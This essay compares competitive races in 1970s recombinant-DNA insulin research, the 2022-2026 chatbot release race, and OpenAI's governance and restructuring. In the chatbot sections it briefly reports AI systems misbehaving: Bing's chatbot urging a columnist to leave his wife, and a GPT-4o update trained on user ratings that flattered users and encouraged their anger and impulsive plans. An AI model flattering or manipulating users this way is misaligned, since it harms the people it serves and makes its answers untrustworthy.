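Harvard and UCSF wanted to copy the natural gene. They would extract the messenger RNA that carries the instructions for insulin from pancreas cells, copy it into DNA and splice that DNA into plasmids. The guidelines allowed this with rat cells in an ordinary secure laboratory, but human DNA required a P4 facility, and there were very few. The rule was based on the fear that natural human DNA might bring unknown fragments with it, such as the genes of a dormant cancer virus.

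Genentech chose instead to have the insulin gene built from chemicals. Biochemists had known the order of insulin's 51 amino acids since the 1950s, so they could work out a DNA sequence that would code for it. Yi explains that the strict rules for natural human DNA did not cover this work, because an artificial gene contained only what the chemists had put there. Boyer had seen rule breaches derail other projects and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. In February 1977 he arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, of the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to make the gene. Riggs later said that the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan".

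Genentech's use of artificial DNA probably helped it win more than the exemption for private companies did, since much of the early work took place at UCSF, which received federal money and had to follow the guidelines. Most of Genentech's advantage came from finding a method that the guidelines treated as less dangerous, and which probably was. Artificial DNA also avoided a biological problem. Animal genes contain stretches called introns, which an animal cell cuts out before it makes the protein. Bacteria can't do this, so a natural human gene would not have worked in them without further processing.

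### The San Francisco breach

In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher in Goodman's laboratory, began splicing the rat insulin gene into a plasmid called pBR322, and the experiment worked. When he began, the NIH's advisory committee had just approved the plasmid, but the director had not yet certified it, as the guidelines also required. Ullrich apparently did not know the difference between approval and certification.

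Accounts differ on what happened next. Cook-Deegan writes that the group discovered the mistake on 1 March and destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after Rutter had talked to the NIH's deputy director. Yi dates the discovery to 4 February, relying on the university's report to the NIH, and says that the researchers then kept working with the material and showed that it contained the insulin gene. If Yi is right, the group knowingly continued for about a month because the result was too valuable to abandon, rather than making an honest mistake and stopping within about three weeks, as Cook-Deegan's account implies.

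They repeated the work with another plasmid, which the NIH certified on 18 April, and announced their success at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the first attempt. Some scientists doubted that anyone could have repeated the whole experiment so quickly, and suspected that the published results came partly from the forbidden plasmid. The story reached the press that autumn. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) noted that the Harvard group was taking considerably longer to do similar work.

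The breach probably endangered nobody. Cook-Deegan describes the replacement plasmid as technically inferior to pBR322 and less safe, and the NIH certified pBR322 in July. But Ullrich's colleagues saw the episode as a sign of what commercial interest was doing to their department. David Martin, another UCSF scientist, complained of "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab". An observer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory at the time found the young scientists intensely competitive, and wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

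Gilbert's group followed the rules and lost time as a result. The Cambridge controversy disrupted their work in 1976. In 1978 they got bacteria to make rat insulin. They needed a P4 laboratory to work with the human gene, so they took their equipment to Porton Down, a British government site built for research on chemical and biological weapons. There they found that a contaminated sample had led them to clone the rat gene again.

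### From a press conference to a pharmacy

Genentech had tested its method on somatostatin, a hormone with only 14 amino acids, and announced that result in December 1977. For insulin, its scientists made the molecule's two chains in separate batches of bacteria and then joined them. They succeeded in the late summer of 1978 and held a press conference on 6 September. By then Lilly had signed an agreement with Genentech to develop and sell the drug. The bacteria still made far too little insulin for a commercial product. According to Genentech, one of its scientists, Dennis Kleid, told Swanson that they couldn't reach the necessary yield, and Swanson refused to hear the word "impossible".

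The NIH began to relax the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and moved faster in the early 1980s. Its committee also started reviewing plans for large-scale production, which Genentech and Lilly submitted voluntarily.

Two events in 1980 made genetic engineering far more attractive to investors. In June the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four, in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, that a living organism could be patented if a person had made it. The case concerned an oil-eating bacterium that Ananda Chakrabarty, one of the few industrial scientists to attend Asilomar, had developed at General Electric without using recombinant DNA. Companies could now own the organisms they engineered as well as the methods they used, which made it easier to keep the profits from their work. In October Genentech sold a million shares to the public at $35 each. The price reached $88 within an hour,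 although the company had no drug on the market, and by the end of the day Boyer's own shares were worth tens of millions of dollars. The Cohen-Boyer patents eventually earned Stanford and UCSF more than $100 million from over 200 licensees, according to the US genome institute, NHGRI.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved human insulin in October 1982, five months after Lilly applied. New drugs took 30.5 months on average at the time. Henry Miller, who led the review, writes in Genetic Literacy Project's *Human insulin saga* (2022) that his team was ready to approve it after four months, but his supervisor delayed because they would be accused of rushing if anything went wrong. Miller tells the story as a complaint about bureaucrats, but it also shows that the supervisor had the opposite incentive to a firm in a race, since he expected to be blamed for a bad approval but not for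 a slow one.

### Commercial pressure or better evidence?

Yi thinks commercial pressure did much to erode the caution of 1974. By the late 1970s, he argues, scientists were complaining more about how rules and patents harmed research than about the hazards of the research itself, and the political push for deregulation and private ownership helped loosen the guidelines. Scientists had a conflict of interest even without companies involved. In 1976 Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had strongly supported the pause, warned that the scientists advising the NIH wanted to do the experiments they were writing rules for.

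Fredrickson and others who worked on the guidelines put more weight on what scientists learned. At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. The discovery of introns suggested that a stray animal gene would usually do nothing in a bacterium. NIH scientists also tested one of the original fears by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and feeding the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Johnson wrote that experience led inevitably to looser rules around the world. He had a product to sell, so his opinion counts for less than that of Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had pressed for caution since 1973. By early 1979 she too worried that the rules were not loosening fast enough.

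The timing of the NIH's decision to relax its rules is also better explained by the evidence on hazards than by pressure from Genentech. Strict rules on human DNA had held back Genentech's academic rivals, and the company had already won the race to make insulin when the NIH relaxed them. Genentech and Lilly did want permission to grow bacteria in large tanks, so commercial interest may well have influenced that part of the guidelines. Other industrialised countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same time. The research on the hazards came from many publicly funded scientists in several countries, whereas for decades nearly all the research on leaded petrol came from one industry-funded laboratory.

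There is much stronger evidence that commercial pressure affected how people behaved under the rules. During the race to make insulin, researchers at UCSF used an unapproved plasmid, may have kept using it after learning it was unapproved, and left it out of their announcement. Even in this case, a purely academic prize might have had the same effect.

The benefit to patients from this speed is harder to judge. Animal insulin worked for most diabetics, and the shortage that Lilly feared had not arrived by 1982, so another year's delay would probably have caused few deaths. Growth hormone is stronger evidence that speed helped patients. Doctors used to extract it from the pituitary glands of corpses, and in 1985 American officials stopped distributing it because several patients had died of a brain disease that it transmitted. Regulators approved Genentech's version, made in bacteria, within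 months. If the 1970s rules had delayed the whole field by several more years, children would have gone without treatment or taken a hormone that might kill them.

The delay seems to have been modest. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, puts it at two or three years at most and considers that reasonable, given how little anybody knew in 1974. Fredrickson supported the rules but saw a paradox in them, because restricting experiments also slowed the research that could show whether the danger was real. He also thought it unfair to judge Asilomar by the fact that the feared hazards never appeared. The same caution applies to the San Francisco breach, which was harmless because the plasmid was safe. If the plasmid had been dangerous, the researchers would have been working with it for weeks, and the public would not have found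 out until the autumn.

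## The chatbot release race, 2021 to 2026

Google decided on its own to keep a capable chatbot from the public. Unlike the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974, it had no assurance that its competitors were holding back too. It announced a public version less than ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Why Google held LaMDA back

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, began building a chatbot as a side project around 2018. Google described it in a 2020 research paper under the name Meena. De Freitas's team wanted to let at least some outsiders use it, as OpenAI had done with its early text generator GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project. His account appears in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft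 an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from March 2023.

Noam Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). Shazeer and De Freitas pressed Google to open it to outside researchers, build it into the Google Assistant and put a demo online. Google tested it internally in the Assistant but released no public demo, and both men left in late 2021 to start their own chatbot company. In 2022 Google let small groups try LaMDA in a tightly restricted app.

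Google's stated reason was that a bad chatbot could do damage, mainly to the company itself. At a staff meeting in December 2022, chief executive Sundar Pichai and head of AI Jeff Dean said Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Gizmodo summarised their argument as saying that a start-up had little to lose, while a Google chatbot that made mistakes could reduce trust in the company's other products. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) reported that James Manyika, a senior vice-president, spoke the same month of "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges".

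These fears had some basis. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into praising Hitler. In late 2020 the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru said Google had fired her over a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA, though Google denied firing her. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, says Google considered releasing a version in May 2022 but dropped the idea when his claims caused a dispute inside the company.

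Google also had a commercial reason to wait. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and a chatbot that answers a question in a few sentences gives people less reason to click on an advert, as Grant and Metz explained in the New York Times in December 2022. A good chatbot would have competed with Google's own best product, which is an example of the replacement effect. It would also have cost more to run. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded Google's DeepMind laboratory and was by then running a competing chatbot company, rejected the safety explanation altogether. "It's not that they were cautious," he said in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, arguing that Google was unwilling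 to undermine its existing revenue.

Suleyman's explanation seems too simple. Giving outside researchers access would have lost Google hardly any clicks, but it refused that too, and in 2020 few people would have used Meena instead of a search engine. Safety can't be the whole explanation either, because the flaws that had kept LaMDA in the laboratory were still there when Google changed its mind. Tools built on LaMDA sometimes invented restaurants, and Google told the Journal that it wanted testers to have its new chatbot even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement. Concern for Google's reputation probably explains most of the early refusals, while the threat to advertising gave senior managers little reason to overrule them. The two motives overlap, because advertisers pay for an audience that trusts Google's results.

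Google's leaders have since given slightly different accounts. Pichai said in October 2025 that the chatbot still had many problems in 2022 and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later anyway, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. Two months later, Brin said in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that Google "for sure messed up" by investing too little in the technology and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". Neither mentioned advertising in these remarks, though executives have little reason to volunteer that motive.

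### A research preview and a code red

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". The underlying model belonged to a series that had finished training early that year. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense or followed harmful instructions, and said it wanted users' feedback to find problems it had missed.

OpenAI did not expect to start a race. Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2023). It had a million users within five days. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). But The Atlantic also reported that OpenAI's managers had hurried the launch after hearing that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI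 staff, was working on a chatbot. Anthropic had finished an early version of its Claude model that summer and was holding it back. If this account is right, the unreleased Claude helped to bring forward the launch of ChatGPT, which then alarmed Google.

Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022. Pichai redirected numerous groups and reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety (which polices harmful content) and other departments to help develop and release AI products. By January 2023 the company planned to show more than 20 new products that year, according to a New York Times report excerpted on Slashdot. The report also described a fast-track review called Green Lane and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept when releasing AI. These are unusually direct signs that a rival's release changed Google's safety process as well as its timetable.

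### Bing and Bard

Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, had a small share of the search market, so it had much less to lose than Google. It told investors that each extra percentage point of the search advertising market would add about $2 billion to its revenue. On 7 February 2023 it announced a version of its Bing search engine with an OpenAI chatbot built in. Chief executive Satya Nadella said at the launch that the race was starting that day, and told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

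Some early users got aggressive replies from the new Bing. In a long conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day, explaining that very long chats could confuse the model. It began relaxing the limits within a week.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event. A promotional example wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares closed almost 8% lower that day, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. The fall probably had more than one cause. Google also presented its AI search plans in Paris that day, and investors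 may have been reacting to how far behind it looked. Microsoft's demonstration also contained factual errors, but its shares did not fall comparably. Investors seem to have considered such errors much worse for the company with a dominant search engine to defend, roughly as Pichai and Dean had feared.

Despite the fall, Google waited only until 21 March to open Bard to people in the United States and Britain. It tried to limit the threat to its main business by keeping Bard separate from search. At a staff meeting that month, an employee asked why a program that was bad at facts should be used for search. Jack Krawczyk, the product lead, replied that "Bard is not search", but admitted that Google couldn't stop people from using it that way (Fortune, 2023).

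Google soon added AI answers to search anyway. In 2023, Fortune recalled, Pichai was still saying that if a parent looked up a child's dose of Tylenol, there was "no room to get that wrong". Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search* reports that a year later, after Google's AI answers had advised people to put glue on pizza, the head of search told staff that occasional problems would not hold back new features. Lemoine had predicted this change in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* in December 2022, saying Google would "bite the bullet" if ChatGPT became a real threat. He was wrong, however, that LaMDA would easily beat ChatGPT.

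Like Hill and Stein's structural biologists, Google's managers seem to have overestimated how much they would lose by coming second. The company's search advertising revenue rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. About two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own code red, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model. OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, said the code red had helped but was not the reason for the release date.

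### Less time for testing

Most of the evidence that competition has cut testing short at AI companies comes from employees and outside testers, many of them anonymous, and companies dispute some of it.

Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google's reviewers had judged its chatbot Bard unready because it could cause harm, and that the head of the review team, Jen Gennai, had overruled them. Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

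The link to a rival is clearest for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual conference. That July, employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that managers had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to beat Google's event, and that a second analysis, finished after the launch, had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It stood by the release, and its published assessment rated the persuasion risk as medium, low enough for release.

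In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to test new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers had six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester calling the change reckless. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) described the cut as going from months to days. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* linked the cut to the 2024 resignation of Jan Leike, an OpenAI safety leader who had complained that products were taking priority over safety.

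OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations faster, and its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework.

The reply about automation is partly reasonable. GPT-4 was a much bigger step than most later releases, and OpenAI had to invent many of its tests during the process. A modest update to a familiar model should need less time. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing, so a week-long test would presumably have missed them. Nobody outside the companies has measured whether the shorter tests catch fewer problems, which would be the most useful evidence.

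Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's limits and safety tests. A short card followed about three weeks later. Google said it had tested the model, the first release was experimental, and it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a commitment to openness it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The delay meant that people were using the model before outsiders could check the tests, though it doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor.

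Another OpenAI failure resulted at least as much from what users liked as from haste. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which then flattered people so much that it encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its review found that automated tests and a trial with users had gone well, but some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. The company had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seem to have rewarded flattery. New York's motorists similarly rewarded lenient garages, but flattery could also harm the users who rewarded it.

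### Lowering safeguards because a rival has

OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, emphasised that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Under a new clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

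Other developers had similar provisions. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind said in its framework that its adoption of the safety measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

The argument for such clauses is strongest for deliberate misuse. If criminals can already get the same help from an unguarded model, a developer that keeps its strict safeguards loses customers and prevents little harm. The argument is much weaker for accidents, because a second unsafe system adds a second chance of disaster. If two systems each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98², or nearly 4%. The clauses also leave each developer to judge whether its own adjustment matters, and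 several adjustments that each look small could together weaken safeguards across the industry.

The threat of retaliation could make rivals more careful, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a developer that has just released a risky system without safeguards would probably not mind much if a competitor relaxed its safeguards too. It might even be pleased, since its own product would no longer stand out for lacking them.

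### Seven weeks at the top

Developers have sometimes held back finished models for months. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. In its published assessment of GPT-4, OpenAI listed the danger of speeding up a race as one reason for the delay. Forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race further, but OpenAI went ahead with the release. In late 2022, OpenAI also built a tool that could copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording, and more than a year later it was still limiting access to a small group of partners.

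OpenAI could delay releasing GPT-4 because no competitor was close. Epoch AI has measured how long each leading model stayed ahead on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of those leads was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1. At the recent pace, the lead would change almost four times while a developer tested a finished model for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

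The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands" 17 times. This exaggerates the rivalry a little, because several models lost the lead to a newer one from the same company. Judging by Epoch's dates, OpenAI's o1-mini lost it to o1, o3-pro to GPT-5, and GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI's o1 led for 98 days, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its model card on 25 March 2025.

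Epoch also counts any increase in the score, however small, as a new lead, and its scores shift slightly when it adds benchmarks. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In the table Epoch published with its count, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.3 to 161.0, with margins of error of several points. Counting only statistically clear changes would lengthen several of the leads, but Epoch expects the difference to be moderate.

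The pace had not slowed by September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and it soon ranked first on a separate index run by Artificial Analysis (2026), just ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 overtook it three weeks after that release.

Losing first place quickly may not hurt a developer much, since most customers don't switch every time the ranking changes. But a shorter lead gives a cautious developer less time for testing. Developers that slowed down in 2026 mostly did so in response to problems, as when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after security incidents.

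### Cheap chatbots and expensive data centres

ChatGPT was free at first, and most of its rivals followed with free versions. Investors paid for much of this early growth. In Khaleej Times' *After the AI binge, companies balk at soaring bills* (2026), a start-up adviser calls this period the era of "subsidised intelligence". Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money even on its $200-a-month plan because people used it so much.

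Developers charge businesses by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. GPT-4 cost $30 per million tokens of input at its launch in March 2023, and GPT-4o cost $5 fourteen months later. In May 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek started a price war in which Alibaba cut some prices by up to 97%, and in June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80%. Stanford HAI's 2025 index found that the price of using a model that performed as well on a standard test as the one behind the original ChatGPT had fallen from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. More efficient chips and smaller models account for part of that fall, and competition made companies pass the savings on.

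Many customers' bills have risen anyway. An AI agent, which carries out a task such as writing and testing a program, can use dozens of times as many tokens as a simple chat. If the price per token falls by 80% and a task uses 30 times as many tokens, the task costs six times as much. By May 2026 prices were also going up, and some companies were switching to smaller or freely downloadable models. One consultant in the Khaleej Times article puts the price per million tokens at $15 for a large model and about five cents for a small one.

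Large technology companies have spent heavily on the data centres behind these products. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from about $410 billion in 2025, according to a count by Tom's Hardware after their first-quarter results. The 2026 total is nearly three quarters of what the United States spent on R&D in 2024. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune, and SiliconANGLE put Alphabet's new range at $195 billion to $205 billion. These totals include warehouses and other projects unrelated to AI.

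Pichai told investors in July 2024 that for Google the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. The difference comes partly from the contest effect and partly from the fact that a company that builds too much can often find another use for the computers. The spending adds to the pressure for revenue, but it doesn't make every delay ruinous, because a company that postpones a new model can keep its data centres busy running the old one as long as computing power is scarce.

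Users have gained a great deal from the release race. By October 2025 more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, most of them without paying. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023), 453 professionals did short writing tasks, and those with access to ChatGPT finished about 40% faster and produced work that evaluators rated 18% higher. Company-wide gains are harder to find. Uber's chief operating officer said in May 2026 that the company's AI spending had produced no noticeable increase in productivity.

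The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, which they multiplied across 82 million users to get about $97 billion for the whole of 2024. The main providers' US revenue from these products was roughly $7 billion that year, or about 7% of the combined total. That is close to the initial share in Nordhaus's estimate, but Nordhaus measured profit, and several of these companies were losing money. Stanford HAI's 2026 index put the value to American consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

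That figure also gives a rough idea of what consumers lose when a developer waits. If each new model were worth 10% more to American consumers than the old one and arrived three months late, each delay would cost them about $4.3 billion. Three more months of testing would be worth that much if it removed a 1% chance of an accident costing $430 billion, or a 10% chance of one costing $43 billion. The comparison leaves out what businesses and people in other countries would lose, and any lives a better model might have saved.

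## OpenAI: a nonprofit's need for capital

OpenAI set off the chatbot race, but its founders had tried to keep financial motives out of its decisions. They created it in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders to lose money if it worked slowly or gave its results away. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described its research as "free from financial obligations". Its backers, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, pledged $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that over the next few years. OpenAI later reported that it had received roughly $130 million in donations, but the computing it wanted cost far more.

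### A promise to stop competing

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter on how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

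The promise addresses the contest effect. A developer willing to help the winner loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to hurry. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, this amounts to lower enmity. When their two teams know nothing about capabilities, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises each team's safety from 1/2 to the maximum of 1. But this works only if the teams would really accept losing, and OpenAI made itself the judge of whether a rival was close enough and careful enough.

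In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out new operating principles that leave out the promise, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That conclusion seems slightly too strong. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, and in 2025 the company agreed with California's attorney general to publish it as the principles it will use. Altman also wrote that he expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other developers to solve safety problems before going further.

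Still, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI-policy groups that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the company has given little indication of how it now regards the promise. The campaign also reports that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is roughly right, a rival may already meet the two-year test.

### Returns of up to a hundredfold

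OpenAI also argued in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. A year later it concluded that staying there would take billions of dollars for computing and staff. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to employees. The nonprofit's board would control it, and a cap would limit what each investor could earn.

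The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. So the cap mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, and it didn't change investors' ordinary reasons for wanting speed. OpenAI later justified the cap on safety grounds, saying that unlimited returns might tempt the company to risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. The reasoning is sound for investors who have already reached the cap, since taking more risk can't earn them any more. But The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would pass 600-fold within ten years.

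On paper, the board had strong powers. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the business, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost everything they had put in.

OpenAI said in 2019 that it would focus on developing technology rather than commercial products. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model within a year. By early 2023 Microsoft had reportedly committed about $13 billion, much of it as computing on its Azure cloud service. In return it got a share of future profits, up to a cap, and a licence to OpenAI's technology. The licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. Microsoft had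 no seat on the board and could not choose its directors, although its largest investment in AI depended on their decisions.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors decided this: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They needed nobody else's consent, and Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

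Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day, and investors began pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. At that price, an employee's shares worth $1 million in January would sell for almost $3 million, but the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman, and it offered jobs to any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman, signed it too. By late Tuesday the board had agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

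The directors controlled the company but not where its staff worked or who owned its computers. If they had held out, most of the staff might have moved to Microsoft, which already had a licence to the technology and had its own shareholders. Toner reportedly told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. That could be true if destroying the company stopped dangerous work, but after Microsoft's offer the work would probably have continued without a nonprofit in charge. Reuters reported that the board also approached Anthropic about a merger, and that Anthropic declined.

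It's hard to tell how much of this was about money. Many employees liked Altman, and the board explained almost nothing to them. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm reviewed the episode and, according to OpenAI's summary, attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of a product. The episode suggests that a board will struggle to remove a chief executive whom the staff, the investors and the main supplier all want to keep. It is weak evidence about whether a board could stop a particular model, because nobody was trying to do that.

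### Do directors have to maximise profit?

OpenAI's directors in 2023 had no legal duty to maximise profit, because they sat on a nonprofit's board and owed their duties to its mission. Many people think that company directors do have this duty, and that a firm could therefore never put safety first. This is mostly wrong even about ordinary American companies, although it has some basis.

The case people usually cite is *Dodge v. Ford* (1919). Henry Ford wanted to stop paying special dividends and spend the money on expansion and cheaper cars. Michigan's Supreme Court held that a business exists mainly for its stockholders' profit and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop the expansion, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

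Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies register, take a similar approach under the business judgment rule. They rarely overrule directors who inform themselves, have no personal conflict and act in good faith. A board that delays a product to avoid lawsuits or protect its reputation therefore faces little legal risk, even if the delay costs billions.

There are two main exceptions. When directors sell control of a company, they must usually seek the best price for its shareholders. They also can't openly renounce shareholder value as a goal, as a Delaware court told the founders of Craigslist in 2010. Shareholders can also sometimes sue directors for too little caution. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed such a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, because its board had no system for monitoring food safety before an outbreak killed three people.

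A public benefit corporation gives directors more freedom. A 2013 Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public purpose in its founding document. A director who delays a product purely to protect outsiders doesn't have to justify the delay as good for shareholders in the long run. But the law doesn't set how much weight each interest gets, so a director who favours profit is usually legally safe too. The law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over the balance, not the people the company might harm. The company has to report to its shareholders on its public purpose only every two years.

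The legal form therefore allows directors to be cautious but does little to require it. Most of the pressure on them comes from other sources, since shareholders normally elect them and executives' wealth often depends on the share price.

### The 2025 conversion

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). SoftBank, the Japanese group leading a $40 billion funding round, could cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

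The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the conversion that October. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is called OpenAI Group PBC.

The restructuring removed the cap on returns. According to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*, the foundation instead got about 26% of the shares, then worth $130 billion, and will get more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft got about 27%, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the share of other investors and employees at around 47%.

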